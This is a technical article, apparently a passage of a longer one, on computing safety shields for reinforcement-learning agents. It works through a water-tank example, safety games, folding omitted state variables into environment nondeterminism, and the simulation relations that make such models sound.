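# Treating omitted state variables as environment nondeterminism in safety shield models

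## Safety shields and the models they are computed from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In a car or a chemical plant, some errors must never happen, even while the agent is learning. A safety shield is a component that restricts or corrects the agent's actions so that a stated safety specification always holds. Shields began as a way to enforce safety in reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents.

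A shield has to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones before the agent carries them out, so it needs a model of what each action can lead to. This shield model is a simplified description of the environment, and engineers compute the shield from it in advance. Quantities in the real environment that are missing from the model's state are called omitted variables. The part of the real state that the model keeps is called the abstract state.

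### Environment, policy and specification

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, an initial state, a finite set A of actions, a transition function P and a reward function R. The probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ is P(s, a, s′). The Markov assumption is that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything from the past that affects the next transition.

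A policy assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their method with a 100-litre hot-water storage tank. The agent controls one valve, which lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy consumption depends on the filling level in an unknown way. The agent's task is to find an energy-efficient way to run the tank.

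Safety is a separate matter. The tank must never run dry and never overflow, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, which limits wear. Alshiekh and colleagues write this in linear temporal logic, a notation in which G means "at every moment" and X means "one step later", a step here being one second:

```
G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
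∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
```

Under the first two lines, the safe levels in whole litres are 1 to 99. If the valve is open now and closed one second later, the third line requires it to stay closed for two more seconds. The fourth line is the same rule with open and closed swapped.

All four lines are safety specifications in the technical sense, meaning that any violation can be detected after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can undo it. "The tank eventually fills up" is not a safety specification, because no finite period of operation is enough to prove that it has failed.

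### Before or after the agent

Engineers can place the shield before or after the agent. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of allowed actions at each step, and the agent chooses from the list. A shield placed after the agent passes on the chosen action if it is safe and substitutes an allowed one if it is not. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding. The more recent terms are pre-shielding and post-shielding, used in the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025).

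Whether the shield sits before or after the agent matters mostly for learning. A shield before the agent is easy to add with some learning algorithms because they accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. A shield after the agent works even with a fixed policy, but it is unclear which action should be credited with the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected action or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. In either case, the shield must stay in place after training because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

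Pre-shields and post-shields are close to interchangeable for safety. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert one into the other. The choices that a post-shield would leave unchanged form the pre-shield's list of allowed choices, and a pre-shield becomes a post-shield once it has a rule for replacing forbidden choices. Both depend on the shield model in the same way.

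### The safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues set up a safety game between the agent and the environment to work out which actions to allow. Könighofer and colleagues describe building the game by removing the probabilities from the MDP and keeping, for each state and action, only the set of next states that can occur. An imagined opponent picks the next state from that set, and the agent wins if no unsafe state ever occurs. A strategy that beats the worst possible opponent also works when the environment isn't hostile and the variation comes from wind, household water use or any other source, provided the sets contain every next state that can actually occur.

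The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The usual way to find it is to compute its complement, the losing states, working backwards from failure:

- L₀ is the set of unsafe states.
- Lₖ₊₁ is Lₖ together with every state in which each available action has at least one possible next state in Lₖ.

A state enters the set by round k if the opponent can force a failure within k steps, however the agent plays. Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer (2014) give the same construction for turn-based games in *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, under its standard name, the attractor of the bad states. If there are finitely many states, the set eventually stops growing, and the states outside it form the winning region. Könighofer and colleagues state that the running time is linear in the size of the game graph. The difficulty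 in practice is that the graph can be enormous.

The tank example is small enough to work through by hand. This reconstruction from the published description uses whole litres and whole seconds. A state consists of the water level, the valve's setting and the number of seconds that setting must still last. When the valve is open, inflow is 1 to 2 litres a second and outflow is 0 to 1, so the level changes by 0 to +2 litres a second. When the valve is closed, the level changes by −1 to 0 litres a second.

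In round 1, the losing states are those from which the opponent can force a failure within one second, whatever the agent does. If the valve is open and must stay open for at least one more second, levels 98 and 99 are losing, because the opponent can add 2 litres, which takes the tank from 98 to 100. If the valve is closed and must stay closed, level 1 is losing, because one litre may drain away. If the valve is free to move, no level is losing yet, because the agent can close it at 99 and open it at 1.

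Round 2 adds the states from which the opponent can force the system into a state found in round 1. With the valve open and two seconds to go, level 96 can become 98 with one second to go, which is already a losing state, so levels 96 and 97 join the set. With the valve closed and two seconds to go, level 2 can become 1, so it joins as well. Round 3 adds nothing, and the calculation ends.

| Valve | Seconds the setting must still last | Losing after round 1 | Added in round 2 | Winning levels |
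|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 | 98, 99 | 96, 97 | 1 to 95 |
| Open | 1 | 98, 99 | none | 1 to 97 |
| Open | 0 | none | none | 1 to 99 |
| Closed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 to 99 |
| Closed | 1 | 1 | none | 2 to 99 |
| Closed | 0 | none | none | 1 to 99 |

Nine states at otherwise safe levels are losing. This fits Alshiekh and colleagues' remark that most of the 602 states in their version of the game are winning and a few are not.

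In each state, the shield allows exactly those actions after which every possible next state lies in the winning region. Suppose the valve is closed and free to move, and the agent wants to open it. After one second the valve will be open with two seconds to go, and the level may have risen by 2. In the table, the highest winning level for that state is 95, so the highest level at which the agent may open the valve is 93. Counting the full three seconds gives the same limit, because the level may rise by 6 in total, and 93 + 6 = 99 is the last safe level, while 94 + 6 = 100 is an overflow.

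The same reasoning applies to closing the valve when the water is low. Without inflow, the tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds. From level 4 this leaves at least 1 litre, but from level 3 it can empty the tank, so the shield blocks closing below level 4. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two thresholds for their shield. It prevents opening above 93, and when the water gets too low it opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

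By the same arithmetic, an open valve that is free to move must close at levels 98 and 99, since another second of inflow could bring the water to 100. A closed valve that is free to move must open at level 1.

Checking only the next second would miss most of this. At level 95, opening the valve leads to at most 97 litres after one second and 99 after two. The level can reach 101 in the third second, and the rule about the valve prevents the agent from closing it before then. Alshiekh and colleagues compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.

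If the initial state lies in the winning region, the specification is realizable, meaning that some shield can enforce it against every behaviour the model allows. Otherwise no such shield exists, and Könighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirements where possible.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given the shield model. For every action it blocks, there is some MDP, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which allowing the action would carry a non-zero probability of an eventual violation. The real tank may differ from that MDP. If its inflow never reaches 2 litres a second, for example, opening at 94 would have been harmless. They also discuss a state in their game where the shield blocks closing even though the water level might stay the same, because the model does not exclude the worse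 outcome.

Some shields allow actions that carry a small risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, keep the probabilities in the model and compute, for each action, the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can achieve after taking it. The shield blocks actions whose probability is too far above that of the safest available action. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by such risks. All actions are acceptable in a safe state, only some in a critical state, and none in a dangerous state. In an unsafe state, the violation has already happened. If we set the tolerated risk to zero and assume that the worst case can occur, the nine losing states of the tank are dangerous, and level 95 with the valve closed and free to move is critical.

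### Why shield models leave variables out

The most pressing reason to omit variables is the size of the model. Each additional variable multiplies the number of states by the number of its possible values, and the backward calculation must cover them all. Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A full model must record which dots remain, and every dot doubles the number of configurations. For one maze, the full model has about 10⁵⁰ states. Leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not whether a ghost catches the player, reduces this to about 10¹². That was still too large to handle in one piece, so Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead and split the work into many models of roughly a million states each. The largest instance still took about six hours on a single processor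 thread.

A shield model may also omit variables because nobody knows enough about the environment to include them. Reinforcement learning is attractive largely where nobody has a full description of the environment, but a shield needs a description of at least the part that affects safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of earlier methods, which require the safety-relevant transition dynamics of the MDP to be known. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their own approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because without some model there is no way to tell which actions are unsafe in which states. They also point out that the model can be coarse. For example, the tank's outflow presumably depends on who is running a bath, but the shield model represents it only as a range of 0 to 1 litre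 a second.

Modelers also omit variables they judge irrelevant to safety. Könighofer and colleagues recommend this where possible, because it can shrink a model enough to make a shield computable even when the best-performing policy is not. For a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, for example, they would drop features such as the temperature and the drone's destination.

Some such judgements are better founded than others. Omitting the dots in PAC-MAN is well justified, because in the model of Jansen and colleagues neither the player's possible moves nor the ghosts' behaviour depends on them. Their assumption about the ghosts is less well supported. They group the player's possible positions into zones relative to a ghost, such as near or far and north or south, and assume that the ghost behaves the same way wherever the player is within a zone. They call this assumption intuitive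 but do not prove it.

Whether a variable can safely be dropped from the model depends on the specification. Temperature may well be irrelevant to whether a drone hits a wall in the next few seconds. But Könighofer and colleagues elsewhere mention a shield that stops a drone from draining its battery before it arrives, and temperature may matter there because batteries deliver less energy in the cold.

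### Guarantees relative to the model

The proofs behind a shield concern the model, and they carry over to the real tank only if the model is conservative, meaning it allows every behaviour that the real environment can show, and possibly more. Könighofer and colleagues list this among the key points of their review: "The guarantees provided by the shield are always relative to the world model." If the model misses some aspect of the environment that matters for safety, they add, the shield cannot prevent the resulting danger. For example, a shield that keeps the system out of every state marked as a collision cannot ensure that a camera has recognised the obstacle. If the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it.

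Jansen and colleagues point out that because the verification step is rigorous, the validity of its results depends only on the quality of the model. Someone who doubts a shielded system can therefore concentrate on a much smaller description of the environment instead of examining a neural network with millions of parameters. They still have to check that description against reality, because computation on the model cannot replace this check.

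The game in the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues has a "paradise" state, which it enters as soon as the observed behaviour departs from what the model allows. From then on, the agent counts as having won, whatever happens to the water in the tank. The rule is reasonable because a shield has to work only in environments that conform to its model, and without the rule the game would count events that the model rules out against the agent. But every action taken in the paradise state leads back to it, so every action counts as safe. A shield built exactly this way therefore stops blocking anything once the real tank has done something that the model rules out.

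## How an omitted variable becomes a choice of the environment

A model that leaves out a variable is conservative only if it still allows everything the variable could have caused. Modelers can ensure this by folding the variable, which means removing it from the model but allowing every next state that some value of it could produce. The tank's shield model does this with the household's water use.

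### The folded model

Write the real state as a pair (x, h), where x is the abstract state and h is the omitted variable, which may bundle several quantities. Let T(x, h, a) be the set of pairs (x′, h′) that can follow when the agent takes action a in state (x, h). If the real environment is an MDP, these are the pairs with a positive probability. Let H(x) be the set of values of h that the modeler considers admissible when the abstract state is x. From x, under action a, the folded model allows the set

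```
F(x, a) = { x′ : for some h in H(x) and some h′,
                 (x′, h′) is in T(x, h, a) }
```

For the tank, x consists of the level, the valve's setting and the number of seconds the setting must still last, while h consists of the inflow and outflow during the coming second. When the valve is open, the inflow in whole litres can be 1 or 2 and the outflow 0 or 1, so the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres. From level 50, the folded model allows 50, 51 and 52 with the valve open, and 49 and 50 with it closed. The thresholds of 93 and 4 come from these sets.

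Folding discards two pieces of information. A rise of 1 litre can come from an inflow of 1 with no outflow or from an inflow of 2 with an outflow of 1, and the model does not record which. It also drops h′, the value of the hidden variable after the step, so the opponent can make a new choice every second. A household that has been filling a bath for a minute will probably keep filling it, but in the folded model the outflow can jump between 0 and 1 at any time.

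The order of the moves also matters. In the games that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the agent selects an action first and the environment responds. Here too, the environment must choose h after the agent has chosen a, because the agent cannot see the outflow in the coming second. If it could, it might safely leave the valve open at level 99 whenever inflow and outflow were about to cancel out. As it is, the agent has to close the valve, because the next level could also be 100 or 101.

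Könighofer and colleagues get the same kind of game by removing the probabilities from an MDP. When their delivery drone flies north, it ends up in the next cell to the north or, if the southwest wind pushes it, in the cell to the northeast. Starting with the wind as a hidden variable and folding it into the environment's choices would give the same two outcomes. In another of their examples, a second drone shares the airspace. The state includes its position, but the model contains nothing about where it is heading, and they assume that it actively tries to collide.

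Alshiekh and colleagues use an observer function that assigns each real state a label, without naming the hidden variable. This omits any difference between states that share a label. In their game, the environment's move is to pick the next label. They define a model as conservative if it accepts every sequence of actions and labels that the real MDP can produce. Their models can therefore depend on earlier observations, whereas F depends on the past only through what the modeler has put into x.

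### What "admissible" assumes

The simplest choice is to use the same set H in every abstract state. For the tank, this assumes that inflow and outflow always stay within their stated ranges, even in situations that arise only because a learning agent is exploring.

A smaller set of values can give a tighter model, but only if excluding values also removes a possible next state. Suppose the household and the tank share a water main, so that an inflow of 2 never coincides with an outflow of 1. Excluding that combination does not change the model, because an inflow of 1 with no outflow produces the same rise. If instead an inflow of 2 never occurred without an outflow, the largest rise would be 1 litre a second, and the agent could open the valve at levels up to 96.

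The restriction can also depend on x. For example, a float might limit the inflow to 1 litre a second whenever the level is 90 or more. A single H for all levels would still include an inflow of 2 at level 95. If H(x) contains only the inflows compatible with the float, three seconds of filling from 96 raise the level to at most 99, so the shield can again allow opening up to 96 instead of 93. If the float then sticks, opening at 96 can raise the level to 102.

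The tighter model therefore relies on the claim that no state of the real system at level 90 or above ever has an inflow of more than 1 litre. Engineers usually prove such a claim by induction, showing that the initial state satisfies it and that every transition under a permitted action preserves it. Operating records are weaker evidence. They may contain no high inflow at those levels only because the previous controller never opened the valve there, and the new agent may well open it.

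### Fixing, ignoring and averaging

Modelers can remove a variable in simpler ways than folding it into the environment's choices. Alshiekh and colleagues give thresholds only for the tank model that uses folding, but the same three-second count can be used to work out what happens under the alternatives.

| Treatment | Change per second, valve open | Change per second, valve closed | Opening allowed up to | Closing allowed from |
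|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding inflow and outflow | 0 to +2 | −1 to 0 | 93 | 4 |
| Fixing inflow at 1.5 and outflow at 0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | 96 | 2 |
| Ignoring outflow | +1 to +2 | 0 | 93 | 1 |
| Averaging | 0 to +2, with probabilities | −1 to 0, with probabilities | depends on tolerated risk | depends on tolerated risk |

Fixing replaces the variable with one typical value. With inflow and outflow in the middle of their ranges, three seconds of filling add 3 litres, so the shield allows the valve to open at levels up to 96. Three seconds without inflow remove 1.5 litres, so the shield allows the valve to close at levels of 2 or more, since at least half a litre remains and "level > 0" still holds. Both thresholds are unsafe in the worst case. The tank can reach 100 after the valve opens at 96, or empty after it closes at 2, within two seconds, and the valve must keep its setting for another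 second.

In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, fixing the omitted variable would be even worse. The model allows exactly one change of level for each valve setting, so the game would enter the paradise state, where the shield blocks nothing, as soon as an open valve raised the level by 2 litres instead of 1. A shield that reread the level each second would at least keep enforcing its thresholds, even though they were wrong.

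No single outflow is the worst case for both overflowing and emptying the tank. Ignoring the outflow means treating it as zero. The threshold for opening stays at 93, because zero outflow is the worst case for an overflow. But the level in the model never falls, so the shield allows closing at every safe level, even at 1, where a single second of outflow can empty the tank. Fixing the outflow at 1 litre gives the correct threshold for closing, 4, but raises the threshold for opening to 96, which is too high.

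Inflow is different because even its lowest value, 1 litre a second, offsets the largest outflow, so the level never falls while the valve is open. Low inflow values therefore add no danger beyond that of the high ones, and fixing inflow at 2 while folding outflow gives the same winning region as folding both. This shortcut works for the tank, but it must be justified separately for each specification, and the shield must not treat a slower inflow as a departure from the model.

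Averaging keeps all the possible outcomes but gives them weights. If μ(h | x) is the assumed probability of h when the abstract state is x, the averaged model has the single transition distribution

```
P̄(x′ | x, a) = Σ_h μ(h | x) · P(x′ | x, h, a)
```

where P(x′ | x, h, a) is the real probability of reaching x′ when the hidden value is h. Suppose the four whole-litre combinations of inflow and outflow are equally likely. An open valve then raises the level by 0, 1 or 2 litres with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. The possible next levels are the same as in the folded model, so a shield that tolerates no risk arrives at 93 and 4 again.

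The difference appears once the shield allows a small risk, as the probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues do. Opening at 94 leads to an overflow only if the level rises by 2 litres three times in a row. The averaged model assigns this a low probability because it draws a new inflow and outflow each second. That estimate can be badly wrong if the real values persist.

The weights are also hard to estimate. Könighofer and colleagues mention a lack of data for estimating probabilities as one reason to use a worst-case model. Even good data may not be enough, because how often each hidden value accompanies a given x depends partly on how the agent behaves. If the agent learns to fill the tank mainly in the evening, when people bathe, an open valve will coincide with a high outflow more often than it did before. Folding requires only the range of the outflow, which is the same in the evening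 as at noon.

### Existential abstraction

The folding formula comes from model checking, the automatic verification of programs and circuits against specifications in temporal logic. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) maps the concrete states of a program to a smaller set of abstract states. One abstract state has a transition to another exactly when some concrete state mapped to the first has a transition to some concrete state mapped to the second. Similarly, an abstract state is initial exactly when some concrete state mapped to it is initial. If the mapping takes (x, h) to x, the transition rule is the folding formula without the action. This construction is called existential abstraction because it only requires that such concrete states exist, and later work such as *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* also uses the name.

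Clarke and colleagues show that this is the most accurate conservative model for a given mapping, since any other must contain at least the same transitions. Their "there exist" ranges over all combinations of variable values, including ones the program can never reach. This corresponds to using one set H everywhere, so they need no inductive proof about which values can occur together.

The method preserves inference in only one direction. If no execution of the abstract model violates a safety specification, no execution of the program does either, but a violation in the abstract model may have no counterpart in the program. Clarke and colleagues also define an exact abstraction, in which a transition between two abstract states requires a transition between all the concrete states they represent. It preserves inference in both directions, but in their experience it allows very little simplification.

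When a finished program is verified, its specification has to hold for every choice in the model. A shield model also includes an agent whose actions can be chosen to keep the system safe, so the transitions have to be kept separate for each action. Merging them would let the environment control the valve as well as the water.

Clarke and colleagues often found it impractical to build the most accurate model, because doing so requires a representation of the full system. They therefore abstract each elementary operation in the program text and combine the results. The resulting model is still conservative, but it can allow behavior that folding rules out. Suppose a pump delivers 2 litres a second to a pair of tanks, and a hidden valve divides the flow between them. Folding the valve's position once keeps the combined rise at 2 litres. If the modeler abstracts each tank's update separately,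 the opponent chooses the position twice, and both tanks can rise by 2 litres in the same second. Clarke and colleagues found the approximation accurate enough to verify an arithmetic circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each and more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

Several groups share credit for the idea. Clarke and colleagues say they run a program on abstract values in the same way as abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s to analyse what values a program's variables can take. Cousot and Cousot (1999) credit a 1992 paper by Clarke and co-authors with introducing the step of approximating a huge or infinite system by a finite one that existing algorithms can check.

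### Disturbances and demonic choice

Control theory has its own form of the construction. A control engineer may write the tank as

```
xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ),   wₜ in W
```

where uₜ is the controller's input and wₜ is a disturbance. In robust control with bounded disturbances, the engineer assumes nothing about wₜ except that it lies in the set W, and looks for a controller that respects the constraints for every possible sequence of disturbances. If x is the level and w the pair of inflow and outflow, the set of all f(x, u, w) with w in W is the folded set. Control engineers keep the separation between controller and environment, and they can work with continuous quantities without first dividing them into whole litres. They discard the disturbance's origin and, in this basic form, any connection between its values at different times.

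In the theory of programs, the corresponding notion is demonic nondeterminism. A program may contain a choice between two commands S₁ and S₂ without any rule for making it. On the demonic reading, the program guarantees a result Q only if both commands do. In terms of the weakest precondition wp, the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees the result, this is

```
wp(S₁ or S₂, Q) = wp(S₁, Q) and wp(S₂, Q)
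```

On the angelic reading, only one of the commands has to lead to Q, so "and" becomes "or". In a safety game, the agent's choice of action is angelic and the environment's choice of next state is demonic. Program theorists also use demonic choice when there is no hidden quantity, for example to leave a decision to whoever implements the program later. The guarantee holds however the choice is made, so the reason for leaving it open does not matter.

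### Freeing a variable or deleting it

Circuit designers have to decide which variables to fold. Robert Kurshan, a researcher at Bell Laboratories, introduced localization reduction for circuits with too many states to search. *Symbolic Localization Reduction with Reconstruction Layering and Backtracking*, by Barner, Geist and Gringauze, describes the technique as either keeping a variable unchanged or making it nondeterministic. The reduction projects every state and transition onto the kept variables, which is again the folding formula without the action. If the kept variables depend on a removed variable, the removed variable loses the logic that computed it and becomes a free input to the rest of the circuit.

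This is narrower than the method of Clarke and colleagues, whose mappings can also keep part of a variable, such as its remainder after division. Barner and colleagues chose the narrower approach because they considered the more general abstractions to need more rounds of refinement and bring little benefit.

Hardin and Kurshan's patent, *Automata-theoretic verification of systems*, describes how a program can choose which variables to free, letting them take any value in their declared range, and which to leave out. The program draws a graph of dependencies, starting with the variables in the property to be verified. One variable depends on another if it receives the other's value, or if the other's value determines whether it receives a value at all. The program then draws a "fence" across the graph, frees the variables on it, and leaves out everything beyond it. If checking this smaller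 model reports an error that the full system cannot produce, the program moves the fence outward and checks again. To keep the model small, it tries to place the new fence where the freed variables have the fewest possible values.

In a graph for the tank, the level would depend on the outflow, the outflow on the taps, and the taps on who is at home. Placing a fence at the outflow frees that variable and removes the taps and the residents from the model. The residents still affect the level, but only through the outflow, which can already take every value their behaviour could produce. If they could also drain the tank through a separate hose, that path would bypass the fence, and the modeler would have to free the flow through the hose too.

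A variable needs a range before it can be freed. Hardin and Kurshan point out that an integer variable without a declared range cannot be freed, because nothing limits its values. In a digital circuit, the range is part of the design, so a single bit can only be 0 or 1. But the tank's outflow range of 0 to 1 litre a second is a claim about pipes and taps that someone has to check.

A modeler can delete a variable h without replacing it if the specification does not mention h and if, for every x and a, the possible next values of x are the same whatever h is. F(x, a) is then the real set of next abstract states for every value of h, so the opponent gains no extra moves. For a probabilistic shield, the probabilities of the next values must also be the same. The energy consumption of the tank's heater meets these conditions. The filling level affects the consumption, but the consumption does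 not affect the level, so the consumption would not appear in a graph of the kind that Hardin and Kurshan draw. The outflow does not meet the conditions, so a modeler who ignores it deletes a variable that should have been freed.

Kurshan, Levin and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Software and Hardware Verification Techniques*, summarise localization as abstracting away the parts of a design that are irrelevant to the property. That is accurate for deleted variables, such as the heater's consumption, but a freed variable can be highly relevant, as the outflow is. For freed variables, Hardin and Kurshan treat distance in the graph only as a sign that a variable is probably irrelevant. They can guess because freeing a variable that matters leads at worst to a false alarm, which the next round of refinement can remove. Wrongly deleting one can hide a real failure without raising an alarm. Their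 program avoids this by reading the dependencies from the text of the design, which lists every assignment. No such text exists for a water tank and the household that uses it, so the modeler has to establish by other means that a deleted variable has no effect on the level.

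## The conditions under which the replacement is sound

Folding omitted state variables into the environment's nondeterminism enlarges the set of behaviours the model allows, but a shield computed from that model is sound only if it also keeps the real system safe. The proof that it does is short, though its premises take longer to state because each is a claim about the real environment.

### Trace inclusion

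A trace is the record of one run, listing the states and actions in order. In the formal definition by Alshiekh and colleagues, a conservative model is an automaton that reads one pair at a time, consisting of an action and the label that the observer function f gives to the current state. After each pair it moves to a new state of its own, which is either accepting or rejecting. They call the automaton an abstraction of the MDP if, for every real trace s₀s₁s₂… with actions a₀a₁a₂…, reading the pairs

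```
(f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁), (f(s₂), a₂), …
```

never takes it out of the accepting states. This condition is trace inclusion: the real traces, reduced to labels and actions, form a subset of the traces that the model accepts. Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that no accepting state is a dead end from which every continuation leads to rejection. The automaton therefore rejects an impossible trace as early as it can.

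A folded model is a simple case of such an automaton. The label is the abstract state x, and the automaton stores only the last x and the last action a. It rejects if the next abstract state is not in F(x, a). Trace inclusion holds if the hidden value lies in H(x) in every reachable real state, because F(x, a) then contains the next abstract state.

### The proof

Let W be the winning region of the game played on the folded model. The backward calculation guarantees that no state in W is unsafe and that every x in W has at least one action a for which all of F(x, a) lies in W. The shield allows exactly those actions.

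The claim is that the real system's abstract state lies in W at every step t, and the proof is by induction:

- At the start, x₀ lies in W, because the specification is realizable.
- Suppose xₜ lies in W. The shield then has at least one action to offer, and F(xₜ, aₜ) lies in W for whichever allowed action aₜ the agent takes. The real next state (xₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁) belongs to T(xₜ, hₜ, aₜ), and hₜ belongs to H(xₜ). By the definition of folding, xₜ₊₁ belongs to F(xₜ, aₜ), and therefore to W.

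Suppose the agent opens the tank's valve at level 93. The folded model allows levels 93, 94 and 95 after one second, and all three are winning levels for an open valve with two seconds to go. Whatever the household does, the real level is one of these three, so the same argument applies from that level.

The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it holds for both trained and untrained agents. It also does not depend on how likely the hidden values are.

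Alshiekh and colleagues prove the same result for their automata. Their shield tracks the states of both the specification automaton and the environment automaton. As long as the shield plays a winning strategy, the specification automaton can reach its error state only after the environment automaton has reached its own. Trace inclusion prevents the environment automaton from reaching its error state in the real system.

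### Minimal interference, and relative to what

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a shield that always controlled the valve itself could be sound too. To prove that their shield also interferes as little as possible, Alshiekh and colleagues use the model to build an artificial MDP. Its states are pairs of an automaton state and a label, and after each action every continuation that the model allows is equally likely.

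If the shield blocks an action, the opponent in the game can force a violation after that action using only moves that the model allows. Because the specification is a safety specification, the violation occurs after finitely many steps. Every finite sequence that the model allows has positive probability in the artificial MDP, so a violation has positive probability whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would therefore fail in this MDP.

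The result holds relative to the class of all MDPs that the automaton abstracts. No shield that is correct for the whole class could allow the blocked action.

Suppose a household's outflow is constant, at either 0 or 1 litre a second. If the level has just fallen by a litre with the valve closed, the outflow must be 1. Opening the valve will then raise the level by at most 1 litre a second, so opening at 96 would be safe. The folded shield still blocks opening above 93. It nevertheless interferes minimally in the sense of the theorem, because the class also contains tanks whose outflow drops to 0 at the next moment. To make the shield block less, the designer has to shrink the class by adding information to the model.

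### Relations that work one step at a time

Trace inclusion compares complete runs and does not detect when an environment refuses some of the agent's actions. Refusing an action only removes traces, so it can never violate inclusion, but a shield may depend on the refused action. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid the problem by definition, since the transition function of their MDP assigns a distribution to every state-action pair.

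In 1998, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues closed the gap in a different way in *Alternating Refinement Relations*. They observed that the usual ways of comparing systems let a component pass the comparison by constraining its environment, for instance by refusing certain inputs. Their alternative, alternating simulation, pairs states of one system with states of another and assigns the choices to different players. For a shield, it relates real states s to model states x that carry the same label, and requires:

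```
for every related pair (s, x) and every model action b
   there is a real action a such that
      for every real next state s′ after a
         there is a model next state x′ after b, related to s′
```

Alur and colleagues interpret this as a game with four moves per round. An antagonist, trying to expose a mismatch, picks an action in the model, and a protagonist answers with a real action. The antagonist then picks one of that action's real outcomes, and the protagonist must find a matching outcome in the model. The relation holds if the protagonist can do this forever, in which case the agent can enforce in reality whatever it can enforce in the model.

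They also define a version of the game for whole runs, in which the players choose complete strategies instead of single moves. Alternating simulation implies this version, but the converse fails. For finite systems, checking alternating simulation takes polynomial time, whereas checking the version for whole runs is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time.

Alternating simulation has a drawback for shields, because the real action a may depend on the full real state, including the hidden part. Suppose some valves have reversed wiring, so that the command "open" closes them, and the model omits the wiring. Every valve has a real command that opens it, matching the model's action "open", so the relation holds. But a controller that cannot observe the wiring cannot determine which command to send.

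Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, give a small example of the same kind, in which two real states share an abstract state but need opposite commands. Their remedy, the feedback refinement relation, requires the real action to be the same as the model's action. In the case of folding, where each real state (x, h) corresponds to the abstract state x, their definition comes down to two conditions for every x and every h in H(x):

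```
(i)  every action that the model offers in x is available in (x, h)
(ii) for every such action a, if (x′, h′) is in T(x, h, a),
     then x′ is in F(x, a)
```

Only condition (i) needs a separate check, because folding defines F so that condition (ii) holds. If both conditions hold, the model includes every behaviour of the real system, and any controller designed for the model works on the real system when the controller receives only x.

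Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse, that the two conditions must hold if every controller that fits the model, when connected to the real system, produces only behaviour the model allows. Removing a transition that can occur in the real system therefore lets at least one controller produce behaviour the model doesn't allow. The removal may still leave a particular shield intact, as fixing the tank's inflow at 2 litres a second does.

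Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, compare several simulation relations by the order of their quantifiers. They show that alternating simulation and feedback refinement coincide when each real state has exactly one abstract state and the real action always equals the model's action. A folded model with an accurate sensor meets both conditions, so the choice between these two relations makes no difference there.

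The relations differ when abstract states overlap, as they do when a reading is compatible with more than one level. Under alternating simulation, the model has to contain only one of the abstract states that match the real outcome. The controller must then remember its previous state in the model to determine which one that is. In effect, the controller has to include the model, which Reissig and colleagues note may have millions of states and billions of transitions. A feedback refinement relation requires the model to contain all the matching states, which removes the need for this memory but makes the opponent stronger.

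Calbert and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff in a two-dimensional system covered by overlapping cells. For one action, alternating simulation needs 4 possible next cells, enough to cover the region the system can reach. A relation without alternating simulation's memory requirement has to include all 15 cells that touch the region.

That second relation comes from *Memoryless concretization relation* (2024). It resembles feedback refinement but lets the real action depend on the exact real state when a sensor supplies it. If a meter measured the tank's outflow and the modeler had omitted the outflow only to reduce the number of states, a low-level controller could use the meter reading to adjust the inflow. The model's action could then be "raise the level by 1 litre", with a single outcome. A shield that never receives h cannot adjust its actions this way and has to rely on feedback refinement.

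### What must be true of the real system

The induction proof uses five premises. Each can fail separately while the other four hold.

**Every real successor is in the model.** A surge of 3 litres in one second breaks the induction at that step. Smaller discrepancies need checking too. For example, real levels are not whole litres, but the whole-litre model still covers them if the gauge rounds down. Adding at most 2 litres to any level then raises the reading by at most 2, and removing at most 1 litre lowers it by at most 1.

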